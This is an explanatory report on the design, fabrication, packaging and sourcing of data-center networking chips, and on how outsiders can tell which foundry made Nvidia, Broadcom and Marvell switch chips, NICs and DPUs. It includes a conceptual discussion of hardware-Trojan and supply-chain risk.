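# Where data-center switch chips, NICs and DPUs are designed and fabricated

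## What do switch chips, NICs and DPUs do, and how are they made?

A large AI cluster consists of thousands of accelerators, the processors (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI models, and a network that lets them work on one job. Three kinds of chip run that network. A switch ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is the chip inside a network switch that forwards packets from one port to another. A NIC (network interface card) connects a server or an accelerator to the network, and Nvidia calls its AI versions SuperNICs. A DPU (data processing unit) is a NIC with its own processor cores, which run networking, storage and security tasks separately from the server's main processor.

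Most companies that design these chips send the finished design to a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which fabricates chips for other companies. Other contractors then package the chips, test them and mount them on boards. A buyer who switches network vendors may therefore get a product from entirely different suppliers, or one from the same suppliers under a different brand.

### One message, from memory to memory

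After finishing its share of a training step, an accelerator might have to send 10 megabytes of results to another accelerator some rows away. At 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the transfer takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and the rest of the job may have to wait for it. Ordinary networking is too slow for this because the operating system copies the data within memory before sending it. AI clusters instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the sending NIC reads data directly from one machine's memory and the receiving NIC writes it directly into another's. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension called GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the NIC access the accelerator's own memory without going through the server's.

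The NIC cuts the data into packets, addresses them and controls when each one leaves. In some recent designs it also selects among several parallel networks. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Nvidia's Ethernet system. The NIC divides its 800 Gb/s into four 200 Gb/s links, each leading into a separate network, or plane. For every destination, it estimates the congestion on each plane by timing probe packets and counting warnings from the switches. When a packet is ready, the NIC excludes any congested or broken plane and puts the packet in the shortest queue among the remaining planes.

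The packet then reaches a leaf switch, which connects directly to servers, and the ASIC reads its destination address. If the receiver is on another leaf, the packet must go through a spine switch, which connects the leaves to one another. Usually any of several spines will do. A conventional Ethernet switch picks one by applying a fixed formula to the address fields, so every packet in a flow takes the same route. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network with 16 equally short routes between two distant endpoints. Two flows have a one in sixteen chance of landing on the same route, in which case each gets half the bandwidth. These collisions average out in web traffic, which has many small flows, but not in AI training, which sends a few very large ones.

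Nvidia's switch ASIC instead checks the queue on every eligible port and sends each packet to one of the least busy. In a test on 64 servers, Khashab and colleagues found that the median pair of accelerators got 300 Gb/s under the fixed formula, and some pairs got as little as 25 Gb/s. With packet-by-packet routing, 99 per cent of pairs got at least 377 Gb/s. Nvidia ran this test on its own product, so it is good evidence that the mechanism works but weak evidence that Nvidia's switches outperform those of rival vendors, some of whom also spread packets individually.

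The spine only has to send the packet down to the receiver's leaf, which passes it to the receiving NIC. By now the packets may be out of order. The NIC writes each one into its proper place in the accelerator's memory as it arrives, so the application doesn't have to handle the disorder.

So the switch and the NIC share one job and have to coordinate, which affects purchasing. The *AI Network Solution Guide* from Arista, which sells switches, says that vendors' versions of RDMA on Ethernet differ so much that virtually every AI network uses a single NIC vendor. A flaw in that vendor's NIC is then present at every endpoint in the cluster.

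### The networks and their two languages

The message above crossed the scale-out network, which joins servers and racks across a cluster. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins accelerators inside a server or rack. Arista says scale-up networks connect 4 to 72 accelerators today, commonly with ten times the scale-out network's bandwidth per accelerator. Scale-across links join the scale-out networks of separate data centers. A front-end network carries storage, management and user traffic.

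*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a working cluster that puts NICs and DPUs on two physically separate networks so that large file transfers don't disturb the training run. AMD's Pollara NICs carry the training traffic through Arista switches, while DPUs from AMD's Pensando line bring in data and save checkpoints at about 200 Gb/s per server.

Scale-out networks use either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is a system for computing clusters, with its own adapters, links and switches, and has included RDMA from the start. Its current high-end switches come from Nvidia. Ethernet is the open standard that most data centers run, and several companies sell switch chips for it. It gained RDMA later, through a protocol called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

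RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) adopted InfiniBand's transport rules largely unchanged, according to Hoefler and colleagues, including the requirement that the network lose no packets and deliver them in order. Ethernet meets this requirement with pause signals, which can spread local congestion to unrelated traffic. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Microsoft and others announced in 2023, has since written a replacement that tolerates lost and out-of-order packets.

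### What a DPU adds

Cloud companies increasingly rent out whole AI servers, which gives the tenant control of the operating system and access to any security software running on it. A DPU gives the cloud company a second computer that the tenant cannot log into, placed at the server's network connection. At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia described the DPU as a server in front of the server (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The cloud company uses it to control which machines and storage volumes a tenant can reach. Nvidia has recently added dedicated connections from the DPU to the SuperNICs, so the tenant can send data through a SuperNIC but cannot configure it.

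Amazon's cloud division, AWS, builds its own equivalent, the Nitro Cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the storage and network encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, which neither AWS staff nor customer code on the main processors can access. The controlling card also checks the server's firmware before letting the main processors start.

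Trust in a DPU depends on its separation from the host and on a chain of start-up checks, which begins with code fixed in the silicon and in which each piece of software verifies the next. These checks can catch altered firmware, but not an altered circuit that still passes them. Such tampering is in one respect worse in a DPU than in a switch, because the DPU holds the encryption keys, while the switch may handle only encrypted packets.

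### From design to circuit board

**Architecture and circuit design.** The vendor's engineers decide how many ports the chip has, how it stores packets and how it routes them, then turn these decisions into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. They use design software from specialist firms and often licensed circuit blocks. A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, could come from the in-house team, the block supplier or the software tools, which the survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* treats as separate routes of attack.

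Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rank the designer as the most dangerous insider. On their scale, a Trojan plot that includes everyone scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer 6. They reason that a designer knows which rare input will never come up in testing and can use it as the trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout. The scores only give an order, and they reflect what each party could do, not how likely it is to try.

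**Layout.** The vendor or an outside design house arranges the gates and wires as a geometric drawing, then sends the file to the foundry. HiPEAC, a European computing research network, describes this sequence. Designers use standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for one manufacturing process, commonly supplied by the foundry. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) considers a foundry that doctors the descriptions of those cells to leave room for a Trojan. Whoever does the layout can alter the circuit or delay sending the file to the foundry.

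**Masks.** The foundry or a specialist mask shop turns the chip's drawing into masks, the plates used to print each layer with light. A change to a mask appears on every chip printed from it, and a defective mask stops production until a replacement is made.

**Wafer fabrication.** The foundry builds up the chip's layers on silicon discs, which takes months for an advanced chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) notes that a fully malicious foundry could change almost anything, from the chemistry of single transistors to large parts of the layout, and that no practical defense works against an attacker with unlimited capabilities. The paper studies a more limited attacker, who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. An earthquake, a blockade or an export rule would do the most damage at this step because few plants can do the work.

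**Wafer test, packaging and final test.** The foundry or a test contractor probes each die (one chip's worth of silicon) and marks the bad ones. Then the foundry's own packaging operation, or an OSAT (a packaging and test contractor such as ASE or Amkor), cuts up the wafer, mounts the dies on a substrate and tests the finished part. Rekhi and colleagues say that nobody can insert a Trojan circuit after packaging begins. That is right for circuits within a die, but a packager who joins several dies could still substitute one. Rekhi and colleagues consider testing critical because a corrupt or careless tester lets bad chips through. Secret keys are loaded after testing, and this step matters a good deal for DPUs. Finished wafers may have to wait if packaging lines are full.

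During board assembly, a contract electronics manufacturer solders the chip to a circuit board beside its memory and power supply. The manufacturer could tamper with the board by adding a component or loading altered firmware. A shortage of a cheap part can also delay an expensive board.

### Why more bandwidth means new processes and more dies

A switch chip's bandwidth is its number of SerDes lanes times the speed of each lane. SerDes (serializer/deserializer) circuits sit at the chip's edge and send and receive data as fast serial signals. A chip with 512 lanes at 200 Gb/s each has a bandwidth of 102.4 terabits per second (Tb/s), the top of the current range.

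Buyers are eager for each doubling of switch-chip capacity. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* shows that one new chip replaces six old ones. To get 128 ports from 64-port chips, four chips must each use 32 ports for outside connections and the other 32 to reach two more chips behind them. The gain is larger across a whole cluster. Two layers of switches with *k* ports each can connect *k*²/2 endpoints, so 512-port chips can connect 131,072 endpoints and 256-port chips only 32,768. Connecting more than 32,768 endpoints with the older chip requires a third layer, with more switches, more optics and, on Broadcom's comparison, about twice the power.

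But doubling the number or speed of the lanes requires more circuitry at the edge, and the logic in the middle must handle twice as many packets. Chip designers usually respond by moving to a newer process node, a generation of fabrication technology such as TSMC's 5 nm or 3 nm family, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per transistor. (The nanometer figures are now labels and don't measure any particular part of the transistor.) Newer nodes, however, are helping less. Sharada Yeluri, a chip engineering director at Juniper Networks, pointed out in APNIC's *Chiplets* (2023) that on-chip memory, which switches need for storing packets, had stopped shrinking at TSMC's 3 nm node, and that SerDes shrink slowly too.

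The size of the die is also limited, because a lithography tool can expose only so much area at once. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that this reticle limit is 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, on standard extreme-ultraviolet machines. The next generation of machines, called high-NA, prints finer detail but halves the area exposed at once. ASML, which builds the machines, plans to restore the full area with larger masks, and TechSpot gives 2033 as the target for volume production.

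Large dies also waste more silicon because each is more likely to contain a defect. The UCIe Consortium, which sets a standard for connecting dies, gives an illustrative defect rate of 0.1 per cent per square millimeter. At that rate, about 42 per cent of 858-square-millimeter dies would have no defects, compared with 65 per cent of dies half that size. Producing one good large die would take about 2,020 square millimeters of silicon, compared with 1,320 for two good halves, provided someone tests the halves before joining them.

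Designers can therefore split the chip into pieces, called chiplets, and connect them in a multi-die package. Yeluri expected that designs beyond 100 Tb/s would most probably need this approach, and Broadcom did use it for its Tomahawk 6. Marvell, however, has designed a 102.4 Tb/s switch as a monolithic chip, a single piece of silicon, and argues that sending signals between dies adds delay, uses power and introduces errors. A vendor that splits its chip needs a packaging line that can join the pieces, which is one more supplier to depend on. Splitting also makes it easy for products to share silicon. The two versions of Tomahawk 6 use different SerDes chiplets, but Broadcom's product manager told Gazettabyte that the core die is identical.

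### Five levels of shared dependency

A shared dependency is a supplier, plant or team that two apparently separate products both rely on. Two network chips can share a dependency at any of five levels, and each level has different implications for tampering and supply interruption.

| Level | Why it matters for tampering | Why it matters for interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Design team | A hidden circuit or an honest mistake in a reused block enters both products | A legal ban or a loss of key engineers delays the next version of both |
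| Foundry company | One company holds both layouts and could alter either | A sanction, or a decision to favor other customers, cuts both |
| Process family | One doctored cell library can reach both designs | A fault in the process holds up both, even at separate plants |
| Plant | The same staff handle the masks and wafers of both | One fire, earthquake or power failure stops both |
| Packaging line | The same workers could swap dies or pass bad parts | A shortage of capacity strands finished wafers of both |

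The levels are not strictly nested. One OSAT may package wafers from rival foundries, so two chips with nothing else in common may share a packager. Two chips from the same TSMC process family may come from plants in different cities, in which case an earthquake would probably affect only one of them, but a corrupted cell library would affect both. Moving a chip to another foundry also takes much more work than moving it to another plant. A second plant running the same process can often use the existing layout, whereas a second foundry has its own cells and design rules, so the vendor must redo the layout, buy new masks and test the result again.

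## How can an outsider tell where a network chip was made?

Vendors rarely publish where a particular chip was made. An outsider can easily identify the company that sells it and often work out the foundry and the process, but can almost never find the plant or the packaging line. The evidence ranges from laboratory measurements to the small print on the package. The table ranks it by how well it identifies the foundry that fabricated the chip.

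| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown | The process, and so the foundry, of the sample examined | The plant, and whether other batches match |
| Vendor statement that names the chip's foundry | The foundry, often the process | The plant and usually the packager |
| Analyst's inference | The likeliest foundry | Whether this chip follows the usual pattern |
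| Annual report | The company's main suppliers, sometimes their shares | Which supplier makes which chip |
| Vendor statement that gives only "3 nm" | The generation of technology | The foundry |
| Package markings | A country, usually that of packaging | The companies involved |
| Customs origin | A country, under one government's rule | The companies, and the countries of the other steps |

The order would change for other questions. Package markings are poor evidence of the foundry, for example, but they can be the best public evidence of the country where the chip was packaged. Vendor statements rank low only when they are vague. A vendor knows which foundry it pays and has little reason to name the wrong one, but many announcements give only "3 nm", and both TSMC and Samsung sell a process under that label.

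### Reading the process from the silicon

A teardown laboratory buys the product, takes the chip off its board and removes the package, usually with acid. The bare die often carries the designer's name and an internal part number. Technicians then cut through the die and use an electron microscope to measure its smallest features, including the distance between neighboring transistor gates, the spacing of the finest wires and the area of one memory cell. Each foundry's process has its own combination of dimensions, so they can match the sample against chips of known origin.

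Outsiders need to combine measurements because a single one can mislead. The smallest memory cell in TSMC's N5 process covers 0.021 square micrometers, and TSMC kept that size for N3E, one of its 3 nm processes. Samsung's 5 nm cell is larger, at about 0.026 square micrometers. Measuring the memory cell can therefore distinguish TSMC from Samsung, but not N5 from N3E.

A related study, the digital floorplan analysis, divides an image of the die into functional blocks. In one such analysis, *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process*, TechInsights took the die out of a Tomahawk 5, Broadcom's 51.2 Tb/s switch chip, and identified the process as TSMC's N5. TechInsights publishes that result but sells the detail behind it. A floorplan study deals mainly with layout, so the identification may rest partly on information that was already public.

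A teardown also covers only the unit examined. In 2015 Apple bought its A9 phone processor from both Samsung and TSMC, and the teardown firm Chipworks found dies of two different sizes in the same model of phone. A laboratory that opened only one phone would have identified only one of the two foundries.

### What the companies tell their shareholders

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report called a Form 10-K. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, which makes it more dependable than a press release, but it describes the company as a whole.

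Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025) reports with unusual precision that TSMC made about 95 per cent of the wafers Broadcom bought from contract manufacturers in the fiscal year that ended on November 2, 2025. The figure excludes the wafers that Broadcom makes itself, mostly in the United States and Singapore, for products such as radio filters and lasers. It also covers chips for everything from set-top boxes to AI accelerators, so it isn't the probability that TSMC made any given switch chip. For packaging and testing, Broadcom names TSMC, Foxconn, Amkor, ASE and SPIL, which ASE owns.

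Broadcom generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers. It warns that TSMC could choose, or be required, to put other customers first at short notice. Most Broadcom products are designed for one process, typically at one plant or foundry.

In its fiscal 2026 report, Nvidia names TSMC and Samsung as examples of the foundries it uses, but its description of manufacturing does not specify which products or how many wafers come from each (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia also uses CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining dies on a silicon-based layer before mounting them on a substrate. Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Networking brought in a little over $31 billion of Nvidia's $216 billion in revenue that year, or about 14 per cent, so a general description of its suppliers mostly describes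 who makes its GPUs and the systems around them.

Nvidia is also inconsistent about location. The chief executive's letter, bound in the same volume, says the company has begun making chips in Arizona with TSMC and lists advanced packaging by Amkor and SPIL as part of its new American production. But the risk section says the third parties that manufacture, assemble, test and package Nvidia's wafers are outside the United States. Nvidia may not have updated the risk section, or the Arizona output may still have been too small to matter. The letter doesn't mention network chips among the Arizona products.

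Marvell describes its manufacturing mainly by country. It says in its fiscal 2026 report that foundries in Taiwan make most of its products, with other sources in China, Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The report lists packaging and testing locations twice. Both lists include Taiwan, Canada, Singapore and China, but one adds South Korea and the other Malaysia. Marvell does not expect new American foundries to be available to it for certain advanced processes "any time soon, if ever". Like Broadcom, it has most of its products made at only one foundry at a time, so it is unlikely, though not impossible, that two foundries make the same switch chip for either company, as happened with Apple's A9.

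Cisco is the vaguest of the four. According to PolicyRisk, a website that collects the risks companies disclose in their filings, Cisco gets certain components from sole suppliers, relies on a limited number of contract manufacturers and regards tension between China and Taiwan as a threat to its supply. In a note reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, Cisco says it has made multi-year commitments directly with suppliers to secure certain components at set prices. These disclosures show that Cisco is exposed to Taiwan, but not which company fabricates its Silicon One switch chips.

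### Tomahawk 5 and Tomahawk 6

TSMC probably makes both of Broadcom's newest Tomahawk chips, but the evidence is much stronger for Tomahawk 5 than for the other. A laboratory examined the Tomahawk 5 die and identified the process, and trade press reports agree.

Broadcom's launch presentation for Tomahawk 6 gave the process only as 3 nm. The Next Platform concluded that this "means it is the N3 process from TSMC". That is a good inference, though it isn't based on examining the chip itself. TSMC made the two previous Tomahawks and nearly all of Broadcom's other outsourced wafers, and a move to Samsung would have meant redoing the layout.

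The 95 per cent figure is not enough to establish where a particular switch chip was made, because the remaining 5 per cent of wafers could hold an entire line of switch chips. The figure also covers a year that ended in November 2025. Broadcom expected equipment makers to have Tomahawk 6 products ready in the first quarter of 2026 and customers to deploy them in the second, so the figure mostly reflects the chips it was selling before Tomahawk 6 reached large volumes.

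The Next Platform's article also includes a sensible inference that proved wrong. Its writer expected the SerDes chiplets around the edge of Tomahawk 6 to use an older 5 nm or 4 nm process, because such circuits gain little from shrinking. When the writer asked, Broadcom confirmed that every part was 3 nm.

A buyer's accurate record would therefore list Tomahawk 5 as TSMC N5 and Tomahawk 6 as 3 nm, very probably made by TSMC, with the exact process version unconfirmed. TSMC offers several versions of N3, and neither Broadcom's statement nor the inference from it identifies a specific one.

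Morgan (2026), in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*, reports that Marvell's newest switch chip uses TSMC's 3 nm process, citing an interview with the manager of Marvell's switch business. Morgan also explicitly guesses that the variant is N3E. Listing the process as "TSMC N3E" loses the distinction between what Marvell said and what Morgan guessed.

Marvell also supplied a photograph of the die, which Morgan notes is rare for switch chips. Morgan counted 76 SerDes blocks in it, assumed four lanes in each and arrived at 608 lanes, of which the product uses 512. Four lanes per block would give only 304, so the total of 608 requires eight. A photograph like this can help an outsider check a chip's layout, but it doesn't show the transistors and wires in enough detail to identify the foundry.

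### Why "made in" has no single answer

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan fabricates a wafer, a contractor in Malaysia packages the dies, and a factory in Thailand solders the finished chips onto switch boards. The chip was arguably made in all three countries, but a label with room for only one leaves out the other two.

Some chipmakers print more than one country of origin on a chip's package. The lids of certain AMD Ryzen 3000 desktop processors read "diffused in USA", "diffused in Taiwan" and "made in China". Diffusion is an old word for wafer fabrication. The processor contains dies from an American plant and a Taiwanese one, and a plant in China packaged them together. If a package names only one country, it is usually where the chip was packaged. The markings on a switch chip are hidden until its heat sink is removed, and they may include only a part number, a date and a batch code.

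Customs authorities need one country of origin to know which tariff to charge, and the American and Chinese authorities choose it differently. US Customs and Border Protection chooses the country where the product last underwent a "substantial transformation" into an article with a new name, character or use. It has long treated packaging a die as such a transformation, so it would call the chip in the example Malaysian.

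Chinese customs officials assign origin to the place where the product last moved into a different four-digit tariff heading. Bare dies and packaged chips share a heading, so a chip fabricated in Taiwan remains Taiwanese wherever it is packaged. In April 2025, when China was charging steep retaliatory tariffs on American goods, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the place of wafer fabrication as the origin, whether or not the chip was packaged.

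The two rules can assign the same chip to different countries. If TSMC fabricated a wafer in Arizona and a contractor packaged its dies in Taiwan, American customs would treat the chip as Taiwanese, while Chinese customs would treat it as American. Once the chip is soldered into a switch, customs officials consider the origin of the switch instead. American officials decide such cases one by one, often giving most weight to where the main circuit board was assembled.

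Shipping records can mislead too. Title and control of most Broadcom products pass to the customer in Penang, Malaysia, according to a note from its accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Broadcom keeps most of its product inventory in a Malaysian warehouse. A shipment from Penang therefore indicates where Broadcom stores and hands over its goods, but the chip may have been fabricated and packaged elsewhere.

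### The plant and the packaging line

Even a perfect teardown can identify only the process used to make a chip, not the plant. TSMC runs the same process in more than one building, and for some processes in more than one country, and it works to make the results interchangeable, so two chips with identical dimensions may come from different plants. An expert can also recognize a packaging method, and a method such as CoWoS points to TSMC as its developer. But ordinary packages from ASE and Amkor can look much alike, and their construction may not reveal which factory or line produced them.

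The batch code on the package usually identifies where a chip was made, but only to someone with access to the vendor's or contractor's records. An outsider's main alternative is the product change notice, which chip vendors send to customers before moving production to another plant or packager. These notices commonly list both the old site and the new one, and distributors post some of them online. But vendors issue them only when something changes, and notices for the most advanced switch chips seldom become public.

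A large buyer can learn more than an outsider by requiring the vendor to disclose the fabrication and packaging sites for each batch and to give notice before either one changes. Some contracts go further. Marvell says that several of its agreements with the US government and federal contractors prohibit or restrict production, assembly and testing in foreign countries or by certain foreign entities.

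## Who makes Nvidia's InfiniBand and Ethernet chips?

Nvidia sells both InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, so a buyer can change protocol without changing vendor. The buyer needs a different switch chip but may be able to keep the adapter in each server, because Nvidia's recent adapters work with both protocols. The foundry probably stays the same too. Every source that names a foundry names TSMC, but Nvidia's product pages for several of the newest chips don't list the foundry.

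Nvidia's InfiniBand switch chips are called Quantum, and its Ethernet switch chips are called Spectrum. Its ConnectX chips are NICs, and its BlueField chips are DPUs. Nvidia uses the name Quantum-X800 for a platform of switches, SuperNICs and cables, while analysts use it for the switch chip inside that platform. Spectrum-X is also a whole system, for Ethernet, and its newest switch chip is Spectrum-6.

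Nvidia sells switches rather than bare chips, the analyst Bob Wheeler told Gazettabyte. A company that sells bare chips has to give equipment makers detailed documents about them, some of which leak or end up online, but Nvidia has less need to do this. The brand on a system is a poor guide to whose chips are inside, since Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others have sold systems built on Nvidia's InfiniBand chips.

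### Quantum-2 and Quantum-X800

Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch chip, launched in 2021, has 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s in all. TSMC makes it on a 7 nm process, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch*, and it contains 57 billion transistors. The A100, Nvidia's flagship GPU at the time and also a TSMC 7 nm chip, has 54 billion, so the two take up about the same area on a wafer.

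The chip in Quantum-X800 handles 28.8 Tb/s, only an eighth more than the chip in Quantum-2. Its lanes run twice as fast, at 200 Gb/s, but it has 144 of them, down from 256. The system gets most of its extra capacity by using four chips, which work as one switch. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that each of the 144 front ports carries 800 Gb/s over four lanes, and that the wiring inside the box takes one lane to each chip. Data entering a port spreads across all four chips and comes back together at the port where it leaves.

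This arrangement allows a much larger network. Three layers of *k*-port switches can connect *k*³/4 endpoints, compared with *k*²/2 for two layers. Each Quantum-X800 chip handles 144 separate links, so three layers can connect 746,496 GPUs. With 36 ports per chip, each at the full 800 Gb/s, three layers would connect only 11,664.

Each port's lanes are spread across four chips, so if one chip fails and the system can keep running on the remaining lanes, every port loses a quarter of its bandwidth but stays connected. This doesn't protect against a design flaw or a tampered photomask, because the four chips are copies of one design.

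A Quantum-X800 switch can also do part of the addition when accelerators sum their results, working on the numbers as they pass through. Nvidia calls this feature SHARP. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the capacity of the optical version at 14.4 trillion operations per second, or 3.6 trillion for each of its four chips. The chip has to read the numbers to add them, so ordinary end-to-end encryption between accelerators won't work. A tampered chip could return a wrong sum in a packet that looks valid. The foundry and design team therefore matter more for a switch that uses SHARP than for one that only forwards packets.

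Nvidia doesn't name the foundry or the process on its Quantum-X800 product page. Patel and colleagues describe the chip as a monolithic die without giving its process. They do give two TSMC processes, N6 and N65, for the small optical engines beside the chip in the version with built-in optics. These could easily be mistaken for the switch chip's process. At its GTC conference in 2025, Nvidia also presented that version's package as TSMC's work. TSMC can package a die that another foundry made, so this is only a hint that it also made the switch chip.

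### Spectrum-4 and Spectrum-6

The process behind Spectrum-4 is much better documented. Wheeler reported in *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch* that Nvidia would build the 100-billion-transistor chip in the same TSMC 4 nm process as its Hopper GPU. Nvidia calls this process 4N, but it is a version of TSMC's 5 nm family adapted for Nvidia. Wheeler was writing before the first samples, so this was still a plan, but a company is very unlikely to move a chip to another foundry after announcing it this close to production.

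Spectrum-4 has 512 lanes of 100 Gb/s each, for a total of 51.2 Tb/s. A quarter of its ports can encrypt traffic using MACsec, a standard that protects one link at a time. The switch decrypts each packet on arrival and encrypts it again before sending it on. MACsec therefore protects data from someone tapping the cable, but not from a malicious circuit in the switch.

It is harder to tell whether Spectrum-4 is a single die, and transistor counts alone don't settle it. Hopper has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimeters. At that density, Spectrum-4's 100 billion transistors would need about 1,020 square millimeters, well above the reticle limit of 858. The same calculation for Quantum-2, using the A100's density, gives about 870. But switch chips contain a lot of memory, which has more transistors per square millimeter than most circuits, so Quantum-2 could easily be one die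 and Spectrum-4 might be.

The structure of Spectrum-6 is clearer than its manufacturing process. The chip handles 102.4 Tb/s using 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s. Patel and colleagues describe a large central die surrounded by eight SerDes chiplets, two on each side, each with 64 lanes carrying 12.8 Tb/s in total. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Commercializes Silicon Photonics with InfiniBand and Ethernet Switches* (2025) describes the same layout. Both accounts draw on what Nvidia showed at GTC, so they count as one vendor statement, but Nvidia has no obvious reason to misdescribe the layout.

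Nvidia says Spectrum-6 is now reaching customers, in versions with pluggable optics and with optics built into the package. According to Nvidia's hardware manual, one liquid-cooled model, the SN6600-LD, has a single chip and 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. The largest model, the SN6800, has four chip packages and 512 ports. If each package contains nine dies, the SN6800 has 36 switch dies, not counting the optics, compared with four in a Quantum-X800 system.

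### One die or nine

In Quantum-X800, a packet enters through a SerDes at the edge of the die, passes through the routing logic, and leaves through another SerDes on the same die. In Spectrum-6, a packet enters through one of the small chiplets, crosses a very short link to the central die, waits there in a queue, and crosses a second link to the chiplet that serves its output port.

The extra crossings use some power and add some delay, but in return Nvidia gets more die edge. A die at the reticle limit has a perimeter of 118 millimeters. Quantum-X800's 144 lanes would need little more than one lane per millimeter around such a die, while Spectrum-6's 512 lanes would need more than four. Designers can place SerDes in several rows, so the perimeter isn't a hard limit, but each row takes area away from the packet logic. Patel and colleagues credit the chiplets with giving Spectrum-6 far more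 edge and area for its SerDes.

Most of the difference in structure between the two current products comes from their very different capacities, and none of it comes from the choice of protocol. An InfiniBand chip with 512 fast lanes would run into the same limits, and a smaller Ethernet chip could fit on one die.

Quantum-X800 needs one set of masks and one process. Spectrum-6 needs at least two sets of masks, one for the central die and one for the chiplets, and the two designs could use different processes or even different foundries. A shortage of either kind of die would limit the supply of Spectrum-6, but Nvidia could redesign the chiplet without redoing the central die.

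The central die is the more valuable target for tampering because all traffic passes through it. A single altered chiplet would carry about an eighth of the traffic. But if all eight chiplets are made from the same masks, a change to those masks would affect every port.

### Adapters that run either protocol

ConnectX-7 is the most recent adapter in Nvidia's main line whose manufacturing process is well reported. TSMC makes it at 7 nm, and it has 8 billion transistors, according to TweakTown and Wilson (2022), in *NVIDIA Shows off ConnectX-7 at ISC 2022*. Wilson's headline calls it a switch, but it is a NIC. Nvidia launched it as the InfiniBand adapter for Quantum-2. It runs at up to 400 Gb/s, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA ConnectX-7 card* lists Ethernet speeds from 10 to 400 Gb/s.

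ConnectX-8 doubles the speed to 800 Gb/s. Nvidia's slides at Hot Chips (2025) show it connecting to both Spectrum-X and Quantum-X, with the same RDMA engine and packet processor in the diagram. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed* (2025) notes that the chip also contains a switch for PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a server. In a server that uses this switch, data can pass through the adapter between a processor and a GPU without going onto the network.

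Nvidia's documentation is most explicit for ConnectX-9, which supports InfiniBand and Ethernet at up to 800 Gb/s, according to Nvidia's manual. The manual's ordering table lists a single part number for a card that runs either protocol at that speed, and the configuration steps include setting the port's link type, so a buyer can choose the protocol after the card arrives.

| Adapter | Top speed per adapter | InfiniBand switches it works with | Ethernet switches it works with |
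|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | Quantum-2 | Standard Ethernet, 10 to 400 Gb/s |
| ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | Quantum-X800 | Spectrum-X |
| ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s | Quantum-X800 | Spectrum-X, including Spectrum-6 |

Nvidia also sells some ConnectX cards for Ethernet only, so a buyer who wants to keep the choice open should check the part number.

Many articles give ConnectX-9 a speed of 1.6 Tb/s, twice the figure in the manual. The larger figure is the bandwidth per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) explains that each server tray in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has eight ConnectX-9 NICs for its four GPUs. A full rack of 72 GPUs has 144 NICs. These NICs connect the rack to others through Spectrum-X Ethernet or Quantum-X800 InfiniBand, so a customer who changes protocol replaces the switches but keeps the NICs.

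A malicious circuit in the adapter could therefore survive a change from Ethernet to InfiniBand. The change might disable a circuit in the logic that handles only Ethernet packets, but one in the PCIe connection or in the part that reads and writes accelerator memory would work under either protocol. ConnectX-9 is an attractive place for such a circuit because it also contains encryption engines, which Nvidia says protect traffic between GPUs. The adapter therefore handles data in readable form before the switches receive it encrypted.

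Some buyers end up with both kinds of Nvidia switch. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) describes Nvidia's eight-rack DGX SuperPOD design as including both Spectrum-X Ethernet and Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches. A buyer who picks InfiniBand for training traffic may want to check whether the storage and management networks still run on Spectrum.

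### BlueField-3 and BlueField-4

BlueField-3 is a 400 Gb/s DPU with 16 Arm processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said it had 22 billion transistors when he announced it in 2021. Nvidia sold it as part of the same platform as Quantum-2 and ConnectX-7, both of which TSMC makes at 7 nm. The best guess is therefore that TSMC also makes BlueField-3 at 7 nm.

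Nvidia announced BlueField-4 with 126 billion transistors, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 with 64 Arm Cores and 800G Networking Announced for 2026* (2025). That is more than five times as many as its predecessor has. BlueField-4 combines a 64-core Grace CPU with ConnectX-9 networking at 800 Gb/s, over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Tom's Hardware describes it as a dual-die package, which suggests one die for the CPU and one for the network.

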